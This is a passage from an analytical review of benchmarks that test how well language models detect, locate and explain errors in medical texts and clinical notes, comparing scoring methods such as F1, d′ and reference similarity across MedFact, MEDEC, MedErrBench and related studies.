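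He and colleagues do not explain Grok-4's F1 of 0.248. Perhaps its explanations were very short or in the wrong format, as the paper documents for other models. When the prompt asked models to write out their reasoning first, localisation improved for most of them, but Grok-4's F1 fell further, to 0.189. The grading could also be at fault, because the check of GPT-4o's grading against human experts did not include any of Grok-4's answers. The score is therefore weak evidence that Grok-4 could not find the errors. If the grading is right, though, people reading its explanations would rarely have learned what was wrong.

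### A checker that always answers "error"

On a test like MedFact, where half the texts are wrong, a program that calls every text wrong gets an F1 of 0.667. He and colleagues tested 20 models, one of them in two modes. The 21 detection scores run from 0.52 to 0.71, and six fall below 0.667. The best is less than 0.05 above that baseline, while the professionals' score is 0.085 above it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro comes close to answering "incorrect" every time. It flagged 2,027 of the 2,116 texts, including 1,000 of the 1,058 correct ones, and its F1 was 0.666. A high localisation score is much harder to get this way, because a program that only answered "incorrect" would score zero. Gemini scored 0.600 by naming 883 real errors, the most of any checker in the table and 186 more than the professionals' average. It would be the best checker for someone willing to read 1,000 false alarms.

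Qwen2.5-72B has the lowest detection F1 of all the models, 0.520, because it flagged so few texts, but it raised only 84 false alarms. Its score on d′, which separates ability from response bias, is 1.10, slightly above XiaoYi and Doubao at about 1.03 and well above Gemini at 0.29. The professionals reach 1.40. F1 ranks Gemini far above Qwen2.5-72B, even though Gemini could hardly tell the two groups apart and Qwen2.5-72B was the best of these models at doing so.

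### Over-flagging

Most of the models flagged correct texts more often than the professionals did, which He and colleagues call "over-criticism". Their examples suggest several causes.

One error comes from confusing salt with sodium. A correct text advises people with high blood pressure to keep their sodium intake to 2,000 mg a day or less. Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking marked this limit as too low because Chinese guidelines recommend limiting salt to 5 g. But 5 g of salt contains about 2,000 mg of sodium, so the text and the guidelines agree.

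In other cases the model flagged text for lacking caution it didn't need. A list of people who should not have a PET/CT scan includes those who have just had a sugary drink. OpenAI's o1 marked the list as wrong because such patients could have the scan later. The prompt may have encouraged this kind of answer, since it included an instruction to look for errors that were borderline or "easily overlooked".

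Some of the objections are reasonable. A text that the professionals passed says that protein powder can improve immunity, especially in people who don't get enough protein. Claude 3.7 Sonnet replied that extra protein does nothing for the immunity of well-nourished people, which seems a fair complaint about the text's opening claim. The professionals who took the test also flagged 22% of the texts labelled correct. Either they made a lot of mistakes or loose statements are hard to tell from false ones, and probably both.

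He and colleagues chose the texts in a way that also inflates the false-alarm rates. They removed a correct text if all seven filtering models had accepted it, so the test lacks the correct texts least likely to draw an objection. Gemini's 95% therefore doesn't measure how often it would object to ordinary health advice. It is still a poor result, because other models among the seven accepted many of the texts that Gemini rejected.

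### Looking things up helps more than arguing

He and colleagues used retrieval to give models reference texts to check against. With three retrieved passages in its prompt, DeepSeek-R1 wrongly flagged 519 correct texts, down from 792 without them, and named 816 real errors, up from 802. Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking, with a single passage, did slightly better than the professionals on this test. It named 723 errors and wrongly flagged 229 correct texts, while the professionals averaged 697 and 233.

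The difficulty is finding passages that address the sentence being checked, because even a more authoritative source is not much use if it doesn't. The passages used here came from the same sources as the test texts, which probably made them unusually relevant. When He and colleagues switched to journals and clinical guidelines, DeepSeek-R1 still raised fewer false alarms than it did unaided (about 598), but it named only 748 real errors. They suggest that loosely related passages lead models to accept unverified claims.

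Making several copies of a model work together increased false alarms. In multi-agent debate, the copies answer separately, read one another's answers and revise their own. This raised DeepSeek-R1's false alarms from 792 to 894. MDAgents uses more or fewer agents depending on how hard a text seems. With it, Doubao identified 125 more real errors but also flagged 118 more correct texts. That looks acceptable on a test where half the texts contain errors, but in a clinic where one reply in a hundred is wrong, the extra false alarms would outnumber the extra errors found by nearly 100 to 1.

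He and colleagues tested five models with these methods, and all five caught more errors but with lower precision. The researchers' explanation is that an agent visibly adds to the discussion when it proposes a new error but not when it agrees the text is fine.

In one example, three copies of XiaoYi read a text on the side effects of too much vitamin C that was labelled correct. Two accepted it. The third objected that vitamin C makes the body excrete uric acid, whereas the text said it increases uric acid production. One of the two that had accepted the text then read this objection and changed its verdict to "incorrect". A single objection was enough to reverse a two-to-one majority, though the objection may be sound, in which case the label is wrong.

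Longer reasoning can do similar damage. Budget forcing makes a model keep reasoning by inserting the word "Wait" where it would otherwise stop. In s1.1-32B, a general reasoning model, it raised the number of wrong texts flagged from 588 to 767 and the number of correct texts flagged from 334 to 731. The model lost nearly all of its ability to separate wrong texts from correct ones, with d′ falling from 0.62 to about 0.10, yet F1, the usual detection score, rose slightly from 0.594 to 0.600.

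Translation changed the results as well, though not always for the worse. On an English version of MedFact, Doubao's false alarms rose from about 455 to 610, but Gemini's fell from about 992 to 879, and both models named more of the real errors. Whether this would hold for texts written in English is another matter. (*MedErrBench*, by Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), also scores location in English, Arabic and Chinese.)

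### Better highlights, worse reasons

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026) tested teams of newer models on 200 hospital discharge summaries, each paired with the doctor's brief account of the hospital stay. Each team had to flag every phrase in the summary that the account didn't support, and explain each flag. Medical experts had already marked the unsupported phrases, so the flags could be scored directly.

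Collaboration helped here, with the best result coming from GPT-5.4-mini, whose F1 rose from 0.415 alone to 0.497 in a team. The instructions may explain some of the difference from MedFact. In one of the three team designs, a moderator keeps only the phrases flagged by at least two of the three other team members and is instructed to treat "lone flags as false positives". That rule would have discarded the single objection in the vitamin C example. However, F1 doesn't show whether the teams improved by dropping false alarms or by finding more unsupported phrases. Even 0.497 is a low score for a task in which the model is given the source document.

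Jang and colleagues also used another language model to check whether the reasons contained hallucinations. Across this task and two question-answering tasks, they made 36 comparisons between a team and the same model working alone. Twelve showed a clear difference. The teams hallucinated less in their reasons in four of these, all with GPT-5.4-mini. They hallucinated more in the other eight, which involved the three other models, so better flags do not guarantee better reasons.

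The choice of model to combine the team's proposals had a large effect. When copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, filled every role on the discharge summaries, about 36% of the statements in the final reasons contradicted the doctor's account. When GPT-5.4-mini combined the same Llama proposals, the rate fell to 12.5%, about the same as for a team made up entirely of GPT-5.4-mini. On the two question-answering tasks, going from three agents to seven changed very little. These rates are approximate because the grader agreed only moderately with human annotators (kappa between 0.44 and 0.55), although the annotators agreed with each other no better.

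In a further experiment, each model received a list of the hallucinations in its own reasons and answered again. GPT-5.4-mini cut its factual contradictions by 53%, while Llama-3.2-3B, the least reliable model, showed no measurable improvement.

### Detectors with explanation built in

The models in MedFact write their objections in prose. Some other checkers split a text into small units, give each one a suspicion score and highlight the most suspicious. Developers often present these systems as explainable by design, because the highlight seems to show why the text failed. *MedHal-Loc* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the highlighted unit is the one that is wrong.

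They took 300 correct statements from MedHallu, a question-and-answer test based on biomedical abstracts, and had a language model insert one error into each while recording the words it changed. The errors fall into four types, with 75 of each: a swapped entity, an altered relation, a wrong mechanism, and an invented fact, such as a median survival of 27 months that is not in the source.

Four detectors then tried to find them:

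- NLI-clause uses a small model to compare each clause with the source passage and score whether the passage supports or contradicts it.
- SelfCheckGPT-NLI works sentence by sentence, on the principle that a false statement tends to conflict with other answers sampled from a model.
- FAVA is a model with 7 billion parameters that its developers trained to mark wrong phrases directly.
- AdaTriple, an earlier system by Chen and colleagues themselves, turns the text into triples such as "bipolar, causes, diagnostic instability" and checks each one.

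A detector that highlights whole sentences will hit the error by chance more often than one that highlights short phrases. In a two-sentence text, a randomly chosen sentence overlaps the error at least half the time. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated how often a random unit of the kind each detector highlights would overlap the error, and subtracted that from the detector's actual hit rate.

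| Detector | Unit | Top choice overlaps the error | Random choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI-clause | Clause | 62.0% | 41.7% | 20 points |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | Sentence | 81.4% | 68.7% | 13 points |
| AdaTriple | Triple | 39.3% | 36.0% | 3 points |
| FAVA | Phrase | 55.3% | about 18.8% | 37 points |

FAVA's figures are not quite comparable, because any flagged phrase that overlaps the error counts as a hit. AdaTriple's 3 points could be due to chance. The most elaborate system, whose design should give the clearest explanation, did worse than a simple comparison of each clause with the source. Chen and colleagues deserve credit for publishing this result about their own detector.

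They blame extraction. In 41% of the statements, none of AdaTriple's triples contained any of the wrong words, so the system could not have pointed to the error however well it ranked the triples. For altered relations the figure was 56%. But better extraction alone would probably not have been enough, because ranking was also a problem. In the 59% of statements where some triple did overlap the error, AdaTriple's top choice was right about 66% of the time, compared with about 61% for a random choice.

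Chen and colleagues also argue that detection and localisation are separate abilities, because a version of AdaTriple came second of five detectors on detection, with a mean F1 of 0.609 over five datasets. The winner scored only 0.611. Flagging every item in a dataset where half are wrong gives an F1 of 0.667. Another detector, HHEM, scored exactly that on three of the datasets, and AdaTriple exceeded it only on MedHallu. AdaTriple's detection is respectable compared with its rivals' but still poor, so MedHal-Loc is weaker evidence than MedFact that a good detector can be a bad locator.

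The study also scores three detectors at 0% for location because they return only a verdict. One of them is a general language model that was not prompted to locate the wrong phrase, so its zero results from how the test was set up. None of the systems tested for location was a leading language model.

The rule for counting a hit is weak for prescriptions because it ignores numbers, compares only words of four or more letters, and requires just one shared word. The paracetamol reply, for example, allows "12 tablets" in 24 hours. The rule would drop the 12 and keep "tablets", so a detector that highlighted the correct advice "Take one or two tablets at a time" would score a hit. The random baseline rises for the same reason, so comparing against it corrects the average but not the individual judgement. If the wrong phrase were just "12", the item would drop out because it has no words left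 to match. Five of the 300 statements dropped out this way, leaving 295.

### Errors with no wrong phrase

A planted error has a known location because somebody put it there. Chen and colleagues also wanted errors that weren't made by changing one part of a sound sentence, so they took 40 wrong answers from MedHallu. They call these natural, although a model wrote them on request. Three language models marked the wrong words in each answer, and their markings overlapped closely, with an average F1 of 0.87. But a human expert who reviewed 18 of the markings accepted only one in full and another in part, and thought most of the marked locations were wrong or meaningless.

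Most of these answers reverse the source's whole conclusion. One says that the type of shin component in a knee replacement has no significant effect on alignment, and that the design of the thigh component decides it. The source concludes the opposite. An annotator could mark "no significant effect", the names of the two components, or the entire sentence, and each choice would be defensible.

The 1 in 18 figure comes from one expert and a small sample. It also depends on MedHallu, where most of the wrong answers misinterpret the question and so may not contain a false phrase at all. Doctors' replies can also be wrong in a single word, such as "daily" instead of "weekly" for a methotrexate dose, and anyone who knows the drug would mark that word.

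Even a specific factual error can be marked in more than one place. A MedFact text says that eye damage from diabetes comes later and is milder in type 1 than in type 2. The professionals corrected it by changing three words: "later" to "earlier", "milder" to "more severe", and "earlier" to "later". Swapping "type 1" and "type 2" would have repaired the text equally well. A model that marked those two labels would have located the error correctly, but a strict comparison with the professionals' marked words would count its answer as wrong. This is a good reason to have a grader read the explanation, as He and colleagues did, even though grading adds uncertainty.

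Omissions are even harder to mark. Suppose a patient mentions liver disease and asks about paracetamol, and the doctor gives the standard adult dose without mentioning the liver. Every sentence in the reply may be true of most adults, so there is no obvious phrase to highlight. In a written objection, a reviewer can explain that the doctor should have asked how severe the liver disease is before recommending a dose.

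## Clinical notes with and without a planted error

The most developed tests of detection, localisation and correction use clinical notes, the records that doctors keep of their patients. The diagnosis or treatment in a note may not fit the patient's findings, just as the advice in a doctor's reply may not fit what the patient wrote. Notes are easier to check in one respect, because they usually include examination and test results, which online patients rarely supply. They also tend to lead up to a single decision, such as a diagnosis or a prescription, so the location of an error is easier to guess.

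### MEDEC

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,848 English texts, each with one error or none. The errors concern the diagnosis, management (the next step in care), treatment, choice of drug, or organism causing an infection. In one text, a 23-year-old man collapses while pitching in a baseball game. On examination, he has a double beat over the tip of the heart and no murmur, but the text gives the diagnosis as aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve). A model has to flag the text as wrong, give the number of the wrong sentence, and rewrite that sentence with the right diagnosis, hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (a thickened heart muscle).

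Most of the texts (3,360) come from medical exam questions. Annotators wrote the right answer into one version of a case and a wrong answer into another. The other 488 texts are real notes from three University of Washington hospital systems. Medical students planted errors in half of these notes, and each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note. A careful reader might therefore catch an error in a hospital note from the text alone, while catching one in an exam case generally requires medical knowledge.

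A wrong exam answer does not always make a clinical note false. One text describes a 50-year-old woman with tiredness, heartburn, pale skin and a fast pulse. The correct version refers her for an endoscopy, while the version with the planted error has "Fecal occult blood test is completed" (a test for hidden blood in the stool). An examiner would mark this down as a poorer next step, but nothing in the note is plainly untrue. Of two doctors who checked the texts for comparison, one marked this version correct and the other objected that the woman needed follow-up after an abnormal smear. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also marked it correct, while several OpenAI models flagged her vitamin B12 as the error.

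Ben Abacha and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier. Two later studies got higher scores. Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting*, showed models similar texts with the answers filled in. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuards*, had several copies of a model check one another.

| Checker | Detection accuracy | Localisation accuracy | Correction score |
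|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 79.6% | 65.9% | 0.45 |
| Doctor 2 | 71.6% | 66.8% | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 65.6% | 0.28 |
| o1-preview | 67.5% | 61.4% | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1 with similar examples | 72.9% | 70.4% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 with similar examples | 74.1% | 69.8% | 0.65 |
| Doubao-1.5 in MedGuards | 77.0% | 71.6% | 0.72 |

The best model score for detection is between the two doctors' scores, and the best for localisation is above both. This is weak evidence that models have overtaken doctors, because there were only two doctors and between them they read 569 of the 925 test texts. When both read the same text, they agreed on whether it contained an error 69% of the time and on the sentence 58% of the time. Doctor 1 named the right sentence, or correctly named none, in 77% of the exam texts but only 42% of the hospital notes.

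The models also differed in which kind of text they did better on. o1-preview's detection accuracy was 73% on exam texts and 58% on hospital notes, and Ben Abacha and colleagues suspect that it had seen the public exam material in training. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on the private hospital notes (75%) than on the exam texts (67.5%), so prior exposure can't be the whole explanation.

The correction score averages three automatic measures of how closely a rewritten sentence resembles the reference, so it is a poor guide to whether the correction is medically right. One reference correction uses the name "Bruton agammaglobulinemia" for an inherited immune disorder. Several models wrote "X-linked agammaglobulinemia", another name for the same disease, which doesn't match the reference wording. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored very low partly because it tended to add an explanation to the corrected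 sentence, which a clinician might well have wanted.

Warner and colleagues replaced these measures with language-model judges, which can accept synonyms, when they added MEDEC's 597 exam-based test texts to their Medmarks suite in May 2026. GPT-5.2 ranks first and GPT-5.1 second on the suite's open-ended tasks, but this ranking combines MEDEC with 12 other tasks, such as writing notes and answering questions about medication, so a model could rank high and still be mediocre at finding errors.

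### One score, two habits

MEDEC's localisation score includes texts with no error, and a model gets credit for these if it names no sentence as wrong. A program that marked every text as correct would therefore score 48.7% on both detection and localisation. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 58.1% on detection but only 35.4% on localisation, which is below that program's score.

The published recall figures make it possible to separate the two kinds of text:

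| Model | Erroneous texts flagged (of 475) | Right sentence named | Clean texts passed (of 450) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 297 | 255 | 352 | 1.1 |
| o1-preview | 452 | 396 | 172 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 with similar examples | 319 | 296 | 355 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 with similar examples | 451 | 412 | 234 | 1.7 |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 are less than a point apart on localisation accuracy. GPT-5 named the right sentence in 87% of the erroneous texts, compared with 62% for GPT-4.1, but it passed only 52% of the clean ones, compared with 79%. GPT-5 is clearly the best of the four models on d′, which corrects for response bias, so it is better at telling erroneous texts from clean ones. However, it still flags too many clean texts. If one note in 100 contained an error, only about 2% of GPT-5's flags would be right.

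o1-preview flagged at least 93% of the errors of every type, while Doctor 1 flagged between 72% and 83%. The doctor's overall accuracy was higher because of the clean texts. Management errors were the hardest for o1-preview to locate, at 77%, and GPT-4.1 located only 54% of them. Ahmed and colleagues put this down to reasoning that spans several sentences. Some of it may also come from items like the stool test, where the planted "error" is just a second-best choice.

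### Similar examples and needless corrections

For each test text, Ahmed and colleagues retrieved the ten most similar texts from MEDEC's training set and added them to the model's prompt as examples, along with their answers. GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 27.7% of the clean texts with no examples, 24.4% with ten random examples, and 21.1% with ten similar ones.

Choosing similar examples improved GPT-4.1's detection only by reducing these false alarms. The model flagged 320 erroneous texts with random examples and 319 with similar ones. With similar examples, it named the right sentence slightly more often, in about 296 texts instead of 288. Most of GPT-5's improvement was also on clean texts. To get the same benefit, a hospital would need its own collection of notes that someone had already checked.

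False alarms lead to further mistakes in a three-step test, because a model that flags a text must then name a sentence and rewrite it. Ahmed and colleagues give the example of "The patient was started on lisinopril", a routine statement about a blood-pressure drug. With random examples in the prompt, models flagged correct sentences like this one and then changed them, which would introduce errors into a real record.

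MEDEC's correction score covers only texts for which both the reference and the model supply a correction, so it leaves out every clean text, including those a model wrongly flags. o1-preview had the best correction score among the original models, 0.70, but it also flagged 278 clean texts, and the prompt asked for a rewritten sentence for each one.

### Three languages

*MedErrBench* (February 2026) repeats the three steps in English, Chinese and Arabic. It keeps MEDEC's five error types and adds five more: laboratory values, physiology, tissue samples, anatomy and epidemiology. The three sets come from separate native-language sources, so none is a translation of another.

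| Model | English: detection / localisation | Chinese: detection / localisation | Arabic: detection / localisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5 | 77.9% / 77.4% | 75.0% / 73.5% | 67.0% / 50.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.2% / 57.7% | 73.5% / 70.5% | 71.1% / 50.5% |
| GPT-4o | 59.6% / 34.6% | 63.0% / 20.5% | 68.0% / 32.0% |

The English and Arabic sets differ in content, so the scores reflect more than language ability. Of the English items, 91% require several steps of reasoning, while 61% of the Arabic items test recall of a fact. Clinicians who reviewed the Arabic set found medical problems, including outdated procedures, in about 12% of it, and the team revised the flagged items.

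MedErrBench attributes the lower localisation scores to the number of choices, since detection is a choice between two answers and localisation is a choice among many sentences. This is true, but it can't explain why, in English, Doubao loses half a point between the two steps and GPT-4o loses 25 points. If the number of choices were the main difficulty, two models given the same sentences should lose more similar amounts. Some models may be bad at reporting the sentence they have identified as wrong.

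MedGuards provides some evidence for this. The system, built by some of the same researchers, gives each text to two agents, which are copies of one model with the same task. If they disagree about whether there is an error, a third agent reads their reasoning and confidence scores and decides. If the system finds an error, it repeats the procedure to choose the wrong sentence, and a final agent rewrites that sentence. On MEDEC, the two copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash disagreed in 11.6% of cases about whether there was an error and in 31.9% about which sentence was wrong.

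Each agent in MedGuards writes out the sentence it flags as wrong, and the software matches this to the closest sentence in the note. Ma and colleagues also tested having the agents give a sentence number instead. This change in answer format, which has nothing to do with medicine, lowered localisation accuracy on MEDEC from 61% to 36% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 54% to 29% for GPT-4o-mini.

This makes the benefit of MedGuards hard to judge. All six models that Ma and colleagues tried on MEDEC improved at both detection and localisation, and localisation improved more in every case. Gemini 2.0 Flash alone had a localisation accuracy of 41.5%, higher than the 36% it reached inside MedGuards when it had to give a number. If the single models also had to give numbers, the matching rule could account for the whole improvement in localisation for that model. The detection scores don't depend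 on matching, and Gemini's rose from 58.9% to 71.3%, so the agents seem to have helped with detection.

Results on MedErrBench are mixed. DeepSeek-V3's detection accuracy in English rose by 28 points and its localisation accuracy by 10, but Gemini 2.0 Flash became slightly worse at localisation in Chinese. The baselines are also uncertain, because DeepSeek-V3's English localisation accuracy when working alone is 31.8% in the MedGuards paper and 58.2% in the MedErrBench paper.

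MedGuards can make the same chain of needless corrections as a single model. If the first step raises a false alarm, the later agents have to choose a sentence and rewrite it, and the published procedure has no step that lets them withdraw the alarm.

### Two versions of one note

Test-builders make an erroneous text by changing a correct one, so most erroneous texts have a correct counterpart. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, August 2026) used these pairs to test 15 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The 680 pairs came from MEDEC's exam texts, the English and Chinese parts of MedErrBench, and a Japanese set called MedRECT. The two notes in each pair differ by one sentence, and the models judged each note separately.

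For each pair of notes, the model may flag only the erroneous version (correct on both), both versions, neither version, or only the clean version (wrong on both). Zhang and Beheshti's main measure, the both-correct rate, is the share of pairs in which the model flags only the erroneous version. Flipping a coin for each version would produce each of the four outcomes in 25% of pairs on average.

Thirteen of the 15 models had an average both-correct rate below 25%. The table shows four models from across the range and a row for the coin. The first column of figures is as published, and the others are approximate values derived from the models' average recall and specificity.

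| Model | Flags only the erroneous version | Flags both | Flags neither | Flags only the clean version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-32B | 28% | 41% | 23% | 7% |
| UltraMedical 70B | 26% | 21% | 48% | 5% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 10% | 75% | 11% | 4% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 5% | 90% | 3% | 3% |
| Coin | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Zhang and Beheshti describe the 13 models as falling below random discrimination. This overstates the problem. UltraMedical 70B has nearly the same both-correct rate as the coin, but it flagged the wrong member of a pair only about 5% of the time. When it gave the two versions different verdicts, it was right about five times in six. The quantity that shows whether a model can tell the versions apart is a difference:

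share right on both − share wrong on both = recall − share of clean notes flagged

This is zero for the coin, about 20 percentage points for UltraMedical 70B and Qwen 3-32B, and only 1 point for Gemma 3-4B, which was close to guessing.

The low both-correct rates also mean that models usually kept the same verdict when the decisive sentence changed, which is a serious fault in a checker but a different one from guessing. Zhang and Beheshti confirm this by multiplying each model's recall by its specificity, which gives the both-correct rate to expect if the two verdicts were independent. The actual rate was below that figure for all 60 combinations of model and test set, at 73% of it on average. The two versions share almost all their text, so a model that objects to something in one will probably object to it in the other.

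A high F1 can hide a model's failure to distinguish notes with errors from notes without them. On the MEDEC texts, the three models with the highest F1 (Gemma 3-4B, Llama 3.2-3B and Mistral 7B) had the three lowest both-correct rates, between 4.5% and 5.9%. All three flagged nearly every note as containing an error, which raises F1 but means they rarely judged both notes in a pair correctly.

The results also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. A cautious version told the models to prefer "no error" when the evidence was unclear. On the English MedErrBench pairs, Llama 3.1-70B's both-correct rate was 9% in its worst run, which used the neutral prompt, and 45% in its best, which used the cautious one. The cautious prompt didn't help everywhere, and with it seven of the 15 models went from flagging most notes to passing most of them on at least one test set. Results also varied by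 language. Qwen 3-8B flagged 36% of the Chinese notes and 69% of the Japanese ones.

None of the 15 was a leading model, even when it was released. Zhang and Beheshti also ran one proprietary model, GPT-5 mini, on the MEDEC pairs. It was right on both versions in 42% of pairs, compared with 24% for the best open model on that set, and the same arithmetic suggests that it was wrong on both in only about 4%. This better model failed less often, but it still gave both versions the same verdict in more than half of the pairs.

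### Does the right sentence show knowledge?

Every prompt in the study required a model that answered "yes" to quote the exact words that were wrong. For pairs in which a model had flagged both versions, Zhang and Beheshti checked whether its quotation from the erroneous note overlapped the sentence with the planted error, and whether its quotation from the clean note overlapped the matching correct sentence.

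On the MEDEC texts, the models cited the true error sentence in an average of 70% of the failed pairs that Zhang and Beheshti could categorise. A second matching method, based on similarity of meaning, gave nearly the same rate. Choosing a sentence at random would find the error about 13% of the time. Zhang and Beheshti conclude that models can locate the relevant content but fail to judge it.

Another explanation is that the models pick out the most consequential sentence, whether or not it is true. A typical exam case describes symptoms and test results over several sentences, then has one that begins "Patient is diagnosed with". A reader with no medical training could guess that any planted error is in that sentence. The prompt makes the guess easier because it lists the kinds of error to look for, such as diagnosis, medication and treatment. Zhang and Beheshti accept that their location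 rates may partly reflect "entity salience", a tendency to quote prominent medical terms.

The clean notes offer a way to test this. A model that suspects a sentence because it is false should leave the corrected version of that sentence alone. The table averages the 15 models' rates in the pairs where they flagged both versions. (It gives 69% for MEDEC where the categories above give 70%, because it weights the runs differently.)

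| Test set | Cited the sentence when it was wrong | Cited the matching sentence when it was right | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEDEC, exam texts | 69% | 43% | 13% |
| MedErrBench, English | 87% | 82% | 9% |
| MedErrBench, Chinese | 70% | 64% | 28% |
| MedRECT, Japanese | 42% | 26% | 10% |

On the English MedErrBench pairs, the models flagged the decisive sentence almost as often when it was right as when it was wrong. Their score of 87%, compared with 9% for picking a random sentence, is therefore only weak evidence that they recognised the error. A fairer baseline would be a simple rule that always picks the sentence containing the diagnosis or treatment.

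The MEDEC result is more favourable to Zhang and Beheshti's reading. The models cited the sentence 26 points more often when it was wrong. In 38% of the failed pairs, they cited the same place in both versions, as would happen if they tended to flag the main decision whether or not it was wrong. In about another 32%, they cited the true error in the erroneous note but objected to something else in the clean one. In some of these pairs, the models may well have detected the error, then objected to the clean note because they were biased towards answering "yes".

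These are also the pairs in which the model is most likely to lack the relevant knowledge. A model that knew the right diagnosis would often have judged the clean note correct, and the pair would have been counted as a success and excluded from the analysis. The figures therefore don't measure how often, in general, a model finds the right location by luck.

Ahmed and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on only the MEDEC texts that contain errors, which removed the yes/no decision from the score. It picked the right sentence in 79% of them, compared with 62% in the ordinary run, so it could evidently locate the error in many texts that it would otherwise have marked as correct. This fits the idea that models are better at locating errors than at judging whether a text contains one. It fits the simpler explanation equally well, because a model that has to pick a sentence will often be right if it picks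 the diagnosis.

Which of the two explanations is right affects how a checker should be built. Zhang and Beheshti suggest systems that first locate suspicious content and then judge it in a separate step. If a simple rule can do most of the locating, the hard part is still the second step, which requires the medical facts.

The location of an error is probably harder to guess in a doctor's reply. Each sentence in the paracetamol reply is an instruction that could harm the patient if wrong, so choosing the most consequential sentence wouldn't lead straight to the 12 tablets. Locating the error correctly there would be better evidence of knowledge than doing so in an exam case with one obvious decision.

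### Why localisation scores are usually lower than detection scores

Zhang and Beheshti's finding seems to clash with MEDEC, MedErrBench and MedFact because the figures measure different things. In those three, localisation scores are nearly always below detection scores, and an error counts as missed if the model judged the text correct. The 70% in the paired study is a share of only the erroneous notes that the model had flagged.

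o1-preview's answers on MEDEC show both patterns at once. Its localisation accuracy was 61% and its detection accuracy 67%, so by the usual scores it was worse at locating errors. Yet in the 452 erroneous texts that it flagged, it named the right sentence 88% of the time, while it passed only 38% of the clean texts. Anyone who looked at the first pair of figures would conclude that it struggled to find the place, and anyone who looked at the second pair would conclude that it struggled to recognise a sound note. The second conclusion is the more useful one, because the model lost 278 texts to false alarms and only 56 to naming the wrong sentence.

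## How written explanations are scored

A model can mark "12 tablets" as wrong without identifying the correct limit of 8, so a test also has to grade its explanation. Some benchmarks measure how closely the explanation resembles a reference text. Others have a judge, usually a second language model, rate it, and others count how many expert-listed points it contains.

### Likeness to a reference text

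*MedHal* contains about 829,000 medical statements, most of which a language model produced from exam questions, clinical notes and summaries of papers. The model under test decides whether each statement is factual and explains its verdict. For the false statements, software converts the model's explanation and a reference explanation into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. It then calculates the cosine of the angle between the two lists, *a* and *b*:

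similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Two texts that point in exactly the same direction score 1.

A simpler version of cosine similarity that only counts words can score a false statement higher than a correct one. If no word repeats within a sentence, the cosine is the number of shared words divided by the square root of the product of the two sentences' lengths in words. One true statement in MedHal, used here as the reference, is "Metformin is most commonly used as treatment for type 2 diabetes", which has 11 words. Replacing "metformin" with "insulin" makes the sentence false, but it still shares 10 of the 11 words and scores 10/11, or 0.91. "Doctors normally start with metformin" is right, but it shares only one word with the reference and scores 1/√(5 × 11), or 0.13.

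Embeddings are better than word counts at recognising paraphrases, so the second sentence would probably score much higher than 0.13. The first pair would still be very close, because its two sentences have the same structure and topic and differ only in which diabetes drug they name.

MedHal's reference explanations make this worse. When an exam question has no published explanation, the reference is just the true statement, and for details taken from clinical notes, it is just the correct detail. If the false statement is "The patient is 16 years old", the reference explanation is "The patient is 10 years old". A model could copy the false statement as its explanation and differ from the reference by only one number. The MedHal paper gives no score for copying, so it is hard to know how good the highest similarity it reports, 0.94, is.

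The table shows detection and explanation scores before and after training on MedHal. Detection is F1 averaged over true and false statements.

| Model | Detection, before → after | Explanation similarity, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.70 → 0.90 | 0.83 → 0.94 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.76 → 0.89 | 0.85 → 0.94 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.41 → 0.67 | 0.41 → 0.93 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.87 (not trained) | 0.83 (not trained) |

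After training, OpenBioLLM's explanations are much more similar to the references than Llama 3 70B's, although OpenBioLLM is far worse at telling true statements from false ones. This similarity is probably because training taught it to write like the references, which usually restate the correct fact briefly. Llama 3 70B may have explained the errors just as well in its own words. The *MedHal* paper acknowledges that similarity is not an exact measure of whether an explanation is correct.

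The score also covers only false statements that the model called false, so missing an error or objecting to a true statement doesn't lower it. OpenBioLLM's 0.93 comes from about 11,500 explanations, while Qwen3-8B's 0.94 comes from about 20,700.

### HalluDial

*HalluDial* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2024) had already tested detection, localisation and explanation together, though in conversations about subjects such as music, animals and food. Each item contains a passage of background knowledge, a conversation and the latest reply. The model must decide whether the reply contains a hallucination, point to the wrong part and explain the problem.

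Five language models wrote 91,785 of the 146,856 replies without being told to make mistakes, and GPT-4 then annotated the hallucinations. GPT-4 also wrote 36,714 deliberately hallucinated replies, recording the location and reason for each hallucination. The other 18,357 are sound replies from an earlier dataset. Most models detected the deliberate hallucinations better than the spontaneous ones. The models in CMHE also caught altered replies more often than generated errors.

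Luo and colleagues scored localisation and explanation by comparing each model's output on 3,200 random items with GPT-4's annotation, using three metrics. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, BLEU-4 counts matching runs of up to four words, and BERTScore compares the embeddings of individual words. Three people also rated the output of three models, including HalluJudge, a small 7-billion-parameter model that Luo and colleagues had trained on HalluDial.

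| Model | Detection F1 (both classes) | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 | BERTScore | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.9 | 52.6 | 29.9 | 69.5 | 83.4 |
| GPT-4, version 1106 | 76.4 | 72.4 | 40.0 | 83.1 | 89.4 |
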